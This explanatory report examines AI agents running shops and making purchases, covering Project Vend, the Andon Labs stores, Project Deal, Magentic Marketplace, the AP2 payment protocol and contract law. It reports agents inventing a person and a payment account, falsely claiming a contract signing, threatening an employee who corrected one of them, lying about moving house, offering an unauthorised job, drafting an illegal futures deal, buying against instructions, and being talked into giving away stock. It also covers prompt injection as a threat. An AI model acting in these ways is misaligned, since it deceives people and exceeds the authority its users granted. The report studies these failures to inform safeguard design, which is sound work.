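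The shop lost money, and the largest single drop came from tungsten cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for one, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without researching them, then bought a lot of cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Checking the purchase alone could not have prevented this, because an order shows the supplier's price and the mistake was in the price Claudius charged its customers.

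It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25 percent staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind, although the six-pack sells online for $15.

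The agent made some things up. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, though nobody by that name worked there, and it threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. It also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at the family's home address in *The Simpsons*.

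### What helped in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model, first to Claude Sonnet 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, and made many other changes. By December 2025, when Anthropic published its report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius was running machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The shop now rarely had a losing week, but it still could not reliably profit from even its most popular items.

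Anthropic counts requiring Claudius to follow set procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering, which made prices higher and waits longer but more realistic. The inventory system showed what each item had cost. Claudius could also send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise and sold much of it at a decent profit.

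A third agent, the "CEO" Seymour Cash, was supposed to impose discipline. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It also made an arithmetic error in a message that reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, giving the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its CEO. Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so a firm that replaces a human approver with a second copy of the same model should expect similar trouble.

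Anthropic changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much each one contributed. The employees who bought from Claudius had also grown tired of pressing it for deals, which would have improved its finances even with the old software.

One engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If onions rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, an American law from 1958, bans such contracts. In another case, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by offering the employee who made it a job as security officer at $10 an hour. It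 had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's minimum.

Anthropic suspects that many of these errors come from training the models to be helpful, which leads them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. It also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). They were playing too, but a shop open to the public would have to expect customers who try the same thing and have more to gain from it.

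### The shops of 2026

Andon Labs gave its later agents more authority. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, and told it to run a shop. The card is a technical trigger because it let Luna pay for stock, which Claudius could never do. But people still made the largest commitment, the lease, which comes to $270,000, almost three times Luna's budget.

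Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), it designed the shop, Andon Market, chose the stock and hired two people, but failed to schedule anyone for the opening day. Andon Labs helped with permits, formally employs the staff and steps in when needed. Luna also sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists vendor relations among its duties. *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna wrote for the shop's blog, claims that the agent secured consignment deals with local artists within 13 days, but an agent's own account is poor evidence of a deal, as Claudius's imaginary contract signing shows.

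Accounts differ on how many decisions people still approve. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, describes the company's businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). An SFGate reporter who visited in September wrote that Luna still needed people to rubber-stamp any decision, as quoted by Slashdot. If the reporter is right, the shop was operational rather than transactional, despite the credit card. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the model.

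In Stockholm, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café with a budget of $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that after about a month the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setup. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late for the baristas to sell sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

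An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona could no longer take earlier orders into account once they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the model equalled or exceeded the takings.

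These shops extend Project Vend to larger budgets and a second company's model, but they don't replicate it independently, because Andon Labs built and ran them all. It is also unclear how much of the loss the agents caused, because a new boutique or café with a human manager can lose money for months too, and nobody opened a matching one for comparison.

### A market with no sign-off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that did include a comparison. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees to buy and sell personal belongings through Claude for a week. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent and gave each participant a budget of $100.

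The agents then met on Slack. Software picked them in random order, and each agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. They had no fixed procedure for bargaining and did not consult their owners while negotiating or before agreeing to a price. The participants had said in advance what they would trade and at what prices, and Anthropic had promised them that the exchanges their agents agreed on would really take place. The system was therefore transactional under a standing authorization, though this doesn't settle whether a court would enforce the deals. Anthropic stresses that the arrangement doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should be deployed in the real world.

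The agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000, or roughly $22 per deal. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals close to 4, the midpoint of a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues using money Anthropic supplied, so the public might be less willing to pay.

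Some results were odd. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog belonging to its owner's colleague, excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home.

### Stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that decided who actually got what, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know this until the experiment was over.

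The table gives Anthropic's estimates of what Opus gained for the person it represented. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model made no difference. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05 to call a result statistically significant.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
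| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average item cost $20.05, so the price gaps amount to about 12 or 13 percent. Some individual gaps were much wider. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking for $60 and letting several buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked for $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35.

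Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed runs, so the results are stronger evidence than a comparison of customers who had chosen their own agents. But the agents chose their own deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found better opportunities, in which case the price estimates overstate its bargaining skill. People with Opus agents would have been better off either way. Anthropic says Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation. Opus 4.5 was no longer the company's best model when the results appeared in April 2026, so the dollar figures are dated, but a gap can recur whenever some people have better agents than others.

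The participants did not seem to notice the gap. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 when Opus made them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This comparison is weaker evidence than the prices. A standard test could rule out chance only if at least 20 of the 28 preferred Opus, so it could have missed a moderate preference.

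Still, Anthropic showed these people the results of all four runs before they answered, so someone whose bicycle sold for $38 in one run could see that it sold for $65 in another. An ordinary customer with a single agent would see only one price.

People also could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to bargain harder. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

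### Microsoft's simulated market

Microsoft researchers tested a different problem, in which an agent could get a better deal by waiting. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional, in which agents represented both sides. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay without a person approving the payment.

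Each customer wanted one to three menu items or building services, plus one or two extras such as outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase as its value to the customer minus the price, and set that value at twice the average price of the items. For example, a meal that costs $11 on average is worth $22. If the agent buys it for $10 at a restaurant with all the requested extras, the customer gains $12. If the restaurant lacks the requested live music, the meal counts as worth nothing and the customer loses $10.

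With a perfect search tool that returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. The agents did worse with an ordinary search. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the longer lists.

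Agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. They did so between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. In the market for building contractors, GPT-4.1, the least biased model, still chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent of the time.

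Accepting the first offer harms the customer when a later offer is better, though not when the offers are equally good. It also harms customers through what businesses learn to do, because if agents buy from whoever answers first, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from lowering its price.

Better models did not reliably avoid taking the first offer. Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake reviews, false credentials and instructions hidden in a business's description, yet it was among the models most prone to this. The agents dealt with each request once and could not learn from bad purchases as a real shopper might. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may compare more offers. Bansal and colleagues conclude that having agents assist people instead of deciding for them has benefits, particularly for high-stakes transactions.

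### Which errors a single approval would catch

That advice works better for some of these errors than for others. Suppose a person had approved each deal just before it took effect.

| Error | What the person would see | Would approval catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Onion contract | A price fixed in advance for January | Yes, if they know the law |
| Duplicate snowboard | A snowboard like their own | Yes |
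| Eggs for a café without a stove | 120 eggs | Yes, if they know the kitchen |
| Metal cube sold below cost | The sale price | Only if they also see the cost |
| Staff discount | 25 percent off one item | Rarely |
| Supplies reordered by mistake | An ordinary order | Only if they also see the stock |
| First offer accepted | A suitable seller at a plausible price | Only if they also see other offers |
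| Haiku's worse prices | A plausible price | Hardly ever |

A reviewer with ordinary knowledge of the business can reject the errors near the top because each is wrong on its own. Those near the bottom look acceptable one at a time. The staff discount takes only 75 cents off a $3 drink, but if 99 percent of customers qualify, it cuts the shop's revenue by almost a quarter.

A weaker agent's prices are even harder to spot. In the toner example, the firm's agent bargained the supplier down to $62 per cartridge. If a weaker agent paid 12 percent more, roughly Haiku's disadvantage as a buyer, it would pay about $69.50. The manager usually pays $70, so she would see a small saving and approve. She could not tell from the order that another agent could have saved her $7.50 more per cartridge.

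Reviewers can catch some of these errors if the approval screen also shows details such as the item's cost, the current stock or the offers the agent turned down. Underpricing and excessive discounts show up in monthly totals if somebody compares them with what the goods cost. Finding a price gap between agents requires comparing their results, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. In its simplest test, Anthropic compared the prices of 44 items that had sold in both mixed runs, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and found an average gap of $3.64.

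A firm could copy this by alternating its toner orders between two agents. At one order a month, 44 pairs of orders would take more than seven years. Fewer pairs might be enough because toner prices vary less than prices for used bicycles and rubies, but the firm would probably still replace both agents before it had a result.

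## The Agent Payments Protocol and purchases made while the buyer is absent

In Project Deal, Anthropic knew every participant and had promised to honor the deals their agents made. But an online shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent can't tell whether the customer wanted the goods, the agent misunderstood her, or somebody tampered with the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives shops and payment companies a way to check what the customer approved. Version 0.2, from April 2026, covers purchases that an agent completes while the customer is away.

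### Who signs the purchase

In AP2, a mandate is a digital record of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The record is signed with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key made the signature and whether the record has changed since.

Each purchase needs two mandates, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which supplies the means of payment. Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as a list of acceptable products or a maximum amount, and doesn't yet refer to a particular order. A closed mandate authorizes one finished order at one price.

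The AP2 specification has two modes, "human present" and "human not present". They differ in what the user sees and whose key signs the closed mandates.

| | Human present | Human not present |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The finished cart and payment | Limits on the cart and payment |
| Who signs the closed mandates | The user | The agent |
| What the merchant and payment companies check | The user's signature | Both signatures, and whether the purchase meets the limits |
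| Stage | Operational | Transactional |

AP2's signatures let a computer determine which side of the threshold between operational and transactional systems a purchase falls on. The published scales of autonomy describe that threshold only in words.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) allows two ways of signing for the user. In one, an outside issuer gives her a digital credential, and an app such as a wallet signs with it after she consents. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows her the limits, collects her consent and signs with its own key. The second is simpler, but the main evidence of what the user approved then comes from the company whose agent bought the goods. AP2 requires that company to keep its signing key where the agent can't access it.

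### How an agent buys while the user is away

One of the specification's examples is a user who tells an agent to "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The agent restates the task as it understands it. It drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with the limits it thinks she wants.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her those limits. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, because AP2 doesn't allow a language model in this role. She confirms her identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and agrees.
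3. The trusted surface signs both open mandates. Each names the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it. The user can now leave.
4. The agent shops and fills a cart. The merchant signs the cart, which fixes the contents and the price.
5. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the cart, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.
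6. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider. The provider checks the amount and the other payment limits, then issues a token that the merchant can use to collect the money.
7. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks that the cart is unchanged and meets the limits on goods and shops.
8. The merchant's payment processor checks the payment mandates again and processes the payment. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

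The merchant and the payment companies must make these checks in ordinary code, even if they use AI agents to talk to customers. AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the text of a web page.

Requiring a mandate is a stronger safeguard than a confirmation prompt that depends on a model recognizing a purchase and asking about it. If an agent never asks the buyer, it has no mandate to show, and a merchant that follows AP2 must refuse the order. But the protocol only controls purchases made through it. An agent with a browser and a saved card can still use a shop's ordinary checkout page, where it may look like any other customer.

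AP2 would also help the toner firm, whose supplier couldn't see its $2,000 limit. The credential provider would have the signed limit and would refuse to pay for a $5,000 order, even if the supplier believed the system was authorized to place it.

### Four carts for one pair of shoes

Suppose the shoes cost $129 today, and the user wants the blue pair for a trip. The agent drafts four limits:

- one pair, from a list that contains the blue style and the red style in her size
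- from either of two named shops
- a total of no more than $99.99
- delivery by June 20

The first three are standard limits in AP2, and the documentation's sample list allows either a red or a blue style. The delivery date needs a new type of limit, which developers can add if they define how software should evaluate it.

| Cart | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pair from the first shop, free shipping | $94 | Goes through |
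| Blue pair from the first shop, $8 shipping | $102 | The credential provider refuses |
| Blue pair from the second shop, whose software doesn't know the delivery limit | $92 | Returns to the user |
| Red pair from the first shop, free shipping | $89 | Goes through |

The second cart fails even though the shoes cost less than $100, because the limit applies to the whole payment. The limit is in the payment mandate, so the credential provider refuses the payment and the merchant never receives a token. The agent can try again later with a cheaper cart.

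Even a simple price limit can be misread. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so "below $100" becomes 9999, yet one of the documentation's examples writes a maximum as 100.50. Software that expected dollars and read 9999 would let the agent spend almost $10,000. Software that expected cents and read 99.99 would refuse anything over a dollar, which would be inconvenient but wouldn't lose anyone money.

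The third cart returns to the user because software must treat any limit it doesn't recognize as failed. The second shop can return an "unresolved constraint" error, and the agent then asks the user to review the finished cart on the trusted surface. If she signs, the purchase switches to human-present mode, and the system is operational again for this order. A merchant can also require the user's confirmation if it isn't sure it can meet her needs, for example because the request doesn't name a specific product. The merchant can therefore demand escalation, which in the earlier cases depended on the principal's own system detecting a problem.

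The fourth cart goes through, and the user gets red shoes. She was looking at the blue pair when she said "these shoes", but the agent took her to mean that model in any color. The trusted surface showed her both pairs, and she agreed without noticing the red one. No limit mentioned color directly. AP2 identifies goods by product number, and in the sample list each color has its own, so a list with only the blue pair's number would have stopped the purchase. If the agent had set no limit on products, anything under the price limit from either shop could have passed, provided it arrived by June 20.

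The protocol doesn't specify how an agent turns a user's instruction into limits. That step depends on a language model, and a mistake there passes every later check unless the user notices it on the trusted surface.

### Matching a cart to a list

With a longer list, the merchant's software has to match every item in the cart to a request and leave no request unfilled. Suppose a user wants two pairs of shoes, one in red or blue for herself and one in red for her sister. The agent finds one red pair and one blue pair. If the software assigns the red pair to the first request, the blue pair doesn't match the second, and the software rejects a cart that could have satisfied both.

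AP2 suggests treating this check as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation that finds how many items can be matched to requests at once. Here it matches two pairs, the blue one for the user and the red one for her sister. The user asked for two pairs and the cart contains two, so it passes. A cart with a third pair would fail because no request would match the extra pair.

This works well when the agent knows the product numbers in advance. It works less well for another of the specification's examples, in which a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. AP2 can limit the total, but it has no standard limit for "near the main stage". The agent could list suitable seats if the seller published their numbers before the sale. Otherwise, it has to leave out the location or use a new type of limit. If the seller doesn't recognize that limit, the user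 has to come back while other people buy the tickets.

Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives limited-run tickets as its example of a purchase made without the human present. Speed matters most for such goods, but they are harder to describe in advance than a particular pair of shoes.

### Expiry, reuse and changes of mind

AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The sample mandates in the documentation last one hour, which may be enough for a ticket sale but not for a price drop that could take weeks. The longer a mandate lasts, the more likely the user's needs are to change. For example, a user may find shoes elsewhere or cancel the trip she wanted them for, and the agent would still have valid permission to buy them.

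An agent also may not present an open mandate again until it receives a signed rejection of its last attempt. Without that rule, it could order the blue shoes from one shop for $94 and from the other for $92. Each order would be under the limit, but the user would pay $186 for two pairs.

The agent's own software has to enforce this rule first. AP2 suggests that ordinary code hold the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing it, so that the language model can't sign two orders by itself. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to. This is a weak point in a design that treats agents as possible attackers. A credential provider could fix it by issuing only one payment token at a time for each single-use mandate.

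Recurring payments are the exception. A user can let an agent pay monthly, for example, with a maximum number of payments and a total budget. Suppose the toner firm allows up to twelve monthly orders of no more than $2,000 each, within a budget of $15,000. If every order costs $1,860, eight orders come to $14,880. The ninth would bring the total to $16,740, so it fails even though it is below the limit for a single order. A total budget prevents gradual overspending that a limit on each order would allow, but somebody has to keep the running total.

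If the manager changes her mind after the third order, she depends mainly on the agent's software to stop further orders. Under AP2, the shopping agent should let users manage their active mandates, but others decide whether users can also do this through an outside wallet. Shajari addresses the same problem at the gateway, which refuses an order approved under an old numbered version of the agent's authority. An AP2 merchant that receives a valid, unexpired mandate may be unable to tell that the user no longer wants the goods.

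Agents may also reveal more than users expect. AP2 lets an agent hide parts of an open mandate from companies that don't need them, so the shoe shop needn't learn which other shop was on the list. But the payment processor receives the amount limit, and AP2 allows a merchant to act as its own processor. Such a merchant could learn that the user was ready to pay $99.99 for shoes it had just sold her for $94. It couldn't change the price of that order, but it could keep the figure for her next one.

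### Verifiable Intent and the move to FIDO

Google and Mastercard have also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what a user authorized. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, describes three parts. The format links the user to a digital key, often through authentication on her own device. It records her limits and what she has delegated. It also shows each company only what it needs, so a merchant and a card issuer may see different portions of the same authorization.

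Kaushik says that AP2 sets out how companies define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent sets out how they prove it. The two overlap more than this suggests, since AP2's mandates are already signed and other companies can check them. The main practical difference is that Verifiable Intent doesn't depend on AP2, so a card issuer could use the same kind of proof for a purchase that an agent arranged through another protocol.

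Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance when it released version 0.2, and Verifiable Intent is also moving to the alliance. Two FIDO working groups, on agent authentication and on payments, will continue to develop AP2. Google says it wants to keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Merchants have more reason to adopt a standard that their competitors' suppliers don't control, but FIDO can't make them adopt it. AP2 also competes with Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and with the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. The OpenAI and Stripe protocol issues a payment token for one merchant and one cart total.

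Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent and limits in different ways. In the shoe example, if every protocol defined "delivery by June 20" differently, merchants would keep sending users back to approve purchases that already met their limits.

### What Visa and Mastercard require

A merchant that accepts a mandate still needs the card network and the customer's bank to accept the payment. Card networks distinguish cardholder-initiated transactions, in which the customer takes part at the moment of payment, from merchant-initiated transactions, in which the merchant charges a stored card using permission the customer gave earlier. The merchant must link a merchant-initiated charge to an original payment that the customer authenticated.

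The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that an AI agent's purchase fits neither kind of card payment, cardholder-initiated or merchant-initiated. The customer isn't there when the agent pays, so the payment doesn't look cardholder-initiated. A merchant-initiated payment has to link to an earlier one, and if the agent chose the shop, the customer may never have bought anything there.

Fraud checks can also block an agent's purchase. Under 3-D Secure, the worldwide system for authenticating online card payments, the customer's bank can assess up to 150 pieces of data about the device, location and behavior behind a payment. An agent in a data center doesn't type or touch a screen, so the bank's software flags the payment and requires proof that a person is present, such as a code sent by text message. The agent can't receive the code, so the payment fails. The software correctly detects that no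 person is present, but it can't distinguish a thief from an agent whose user approved the purchase last week.

Visa released a framework for such payments on April 18, 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). FBT Gibbons reports that Visa's Core Rules now require agent transactions to verify identity as Visa Intelligent Commerce, the network's program for agents, specifies, and to use a token from Visa's system instead of the card number.

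This account of the rules is secondhand, and FBT Gibbons discloses that it used generative AI to help prepare it. The account also uses AP2 mandate names that don't appear in version 0.2. Visa's public rulebook wouldn't answer every question either, because Visa omits proprietary information and some security details.

According to Visa's material for developers, the developer obtains a token specific to one agent and one user. When the user asks the agent to buy something, she confirms the instruction with a passkey on her device. The agent's software can then retrieve the credentials to pay merchants, and Visa sends notifications about the transactions.

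Visa's system, like AP2's absent mode, lets the user authenticate an instruction before anyone knows the final cart. It also has functions for changing or canceling an instruction. If Visa withholds payment credentials once an instruction is canceled, this would handle a user's change of mind better than a signed mandate that stays valid until it expires.

When FBT Gibbons compared Visa and Mastercard, Mastercard's public transaction rules still didn't mention agents. Mastercard had instead addressed agents through products, including Agent Pay and Agentic Tokens. A bank with a question about an agent's purchase could therefore look for an explicit rule if the customer used a Visa card, but would have to infer the answer from older rules if she used a Mastercard.

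Neither network's rules apply if the agent pays another way. AP2 is meant to work with many kinds of payment, and one of its sample absent-buyer purchases uses x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase for paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons notes that these payments settle instantly and that x402 gives consumers no right to reverse them. If the agent buys the red shoes with stablecoins, the user depends on the shop for a refund, whereas with a card she could ask her bank to dispute the charge. She can avoid this by naming her card as the only payment method, which is one of AP2's standard limits.

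### Tests and actual use

Visa describes purchases made in Agentic Ready, a test program in which banks and payment companies try out agent payments with live cards and real merchants under controlled conditions. Participants check that they can enroll a card, issue a token, authenticate the user and approve the payment. The program shows that these steps can work outside a laboratory, but it doesn't measure how many people want an agent to shop for them.

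The tests also don't show how often buyers were absent. Visa says every completed transaction in the program used its payment passkeys and was linked to a verified user's explicit instruction. "Buy this pair for $94" and "buy these shoes when they cost less than $100" are both explicit instructions, but only the second leaves the final purchase to the agent.

AP2 was at an even earlier stage when version 0.2 came out. The roadmap for its first version had listed support for human-present purchases, so the absent mode was new. The documentation's sample agents use imitation payment providers, so anyone can try a purchase without spending money. The documentation also says that AP2 will become critical "in the near future", when users delegate purchases to their agents, but it does not claim that many users were already doing so.

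Forecasts are much larger. Kaushik cites analysts who expect agents to handle trillions of dollars in transactions by 2030, but he gives no figure for current use. FIDO also has an interest in the market that its standards would serve. The forecast depends partly on which sales count as "agentic commerce". Some people may include sales where an agent finds a product and the customer pays for it herself, but these don't show whether people will let agents buy while they are away.

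### Proof of permission is not a remedy

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show that she said not to buy, and the payment company can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task she gave the agent.

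An agent told only to search may still be able to buy, because many services give an agent a general access token when the user first connects her account. The token may still permit purchases weeks later, and a shop that receives a valid token has no way to know about the user's current instruction.

AP2 would prevent the simplest version of this mistake, because a user who only wanted a search would never sign a mandate to buy, and a merchant that follows the protocol would refuse an order without one. AP2 wouldn't help if the user had signed an open mandate for shirts the week before and then told the agent just to look, because the merchant checks the order against the limits she signed and not against her latest message.

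The article's full headline, that Google's records are no help when an agent buys something the user didn't approve, is right about the red shoes but too harsh about purchases outside the signed limits, which AP2 is designed to block. For the shoes, the records would show that the user authenticated herself, that red was on her list, that the shop offered a red pair for $89, and that the agent accepted. This would help the shop prove that it had done nothing wrong. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a user who gives an agent her payment credentials is generally responsible to her bank for any resulting losses.

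According to its specification, AP2 provides evidence to help payment networks decide who is accountable and leaves dispute procedures to others, so it is somewhat unfair to blame the protocol for not refunding the shoes. But the documentation invites that criticism by citing the user's signed mandate as what stops an agent from making an incorrect purchase. A signed mandate can't do that if it lists the wrong items. The documentation's claim elsewhere that limits cap the damage when a model chooses badly is more defensible.

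The records have gaps even as evidence. The mandates contain limits and orders, but their format has no standard field for the user's original words. If the user typed "the blue ones" and the agent ignored it, only the provider's chat log would show the mistake. The provider has an obvious interest in what that log contains. AP2 also has no rule on how long anyone must keep their records.

The evidence is also spread among several companies. Her bank, as the card issuer, might receive the payment mandate, which shows that she paid a particular shop $89. Resolving a dispute about color requires the checkout mandate, which the shop or the agent's provider would have. AP2 suggests that companies could use one mandate to find the other automatically, because both refer to the same signed cart, but version 0.2 doesn't include a way to do this. Until it does, she may need help from the two companies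 she is complaining about.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems. The shirt buyer lacks such a chain, and AP2 tries to provide one.

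The shop's returns policy would probably help the person with the wrong shoes more than any of this. The sample cart in AP2's documentation includes 30-day returns, and the merchant signs the cart, so the merchant would struggle to deny the offer later. A user could ask her agent to buy only from shops with such a policy. AP2 has no standard limit for returns, so some shops' software might not recognize this requirement. Those shops would send her back to approve the cart, giving her a chance to notice that the shoes were red.

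A developer could also have the agent tell the user what it is about to buy and give her an hour to veto it. The delay would rarely matter for discounted shoes, but the concert tickets would probably sell out before the hour was up.

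## When the law holds people to acts that nobody reviewed

If an AI agent orders the wrong goods and the shop won't take them back, the buyer may still owe the price, because American law lets a contract form without anyone reviewing it. Lawmakers wrote the main rules in 1999 and 2000, before today's AI agents existed, for websites that take orders and inventory systems that place them.

Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her shop login and a saved card, and tells it to buy one water filter for under $40. The agent finds one for $36, mistakes the price limit for the quantity, and orders forty without asking her. The bill is $1,440 instead of $36. She changes the filter twice a year, so she now has a 20-year supply.

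### Section 14, clause by clause

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model law for state legislatures. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* repeats UETA's section on automated transactions almost word for word. UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, such as an order through a website.

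UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without human review. The drafters' example is a car maker whose computer orders parts when stock data falls within programmed limits. The filter agent and the shop's checkout software both fit the definition.

Section 14 has three clauses:

1. Two electronic agents can form a contract between the parties they work for, even if no individual knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. This clause covers the filter order if the shop's software accepted it.
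2. An electronic agent and an individual can also form a contract. The usual case is a customer who clicks "I agree" on a website when she is free to refuse and has reason to know that the click completes the deal. The clause would also cover the filter order if an employee of a small shop read it and accepted it.
3. Ordinary law determines the terms. The price, the quantity and any right to return the filters therefore depend on contract law and the shop's conditions, and UETA adds nothing to them.

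The first two clauses establish only that a contract can arise this way. The drafters explain that section 14 rules out the argument that no contract exists because no human intended the particular deal. In their view, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine.

A court would still have to find an offer and an acceptance. The woman can normally withdraw her order if she notices the mistake before the shop accepts it, which under some shops' terms doesn't happen until the goods ship. Once the filters have shipped, a contract for forty very probably exists, unless she can show that the order wasn't hers or that the mistake releases her from the contract.

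### Whose order it was

Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributed to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments extend this to the acts of that person's electronic agent. In the comments' examples, a purchase order carrying a buyer's name is attributed to the buyer whether the buyer types the name, an authorized employee types it, or the buyer's computer issues the order because stock data has fallen within set parameters.

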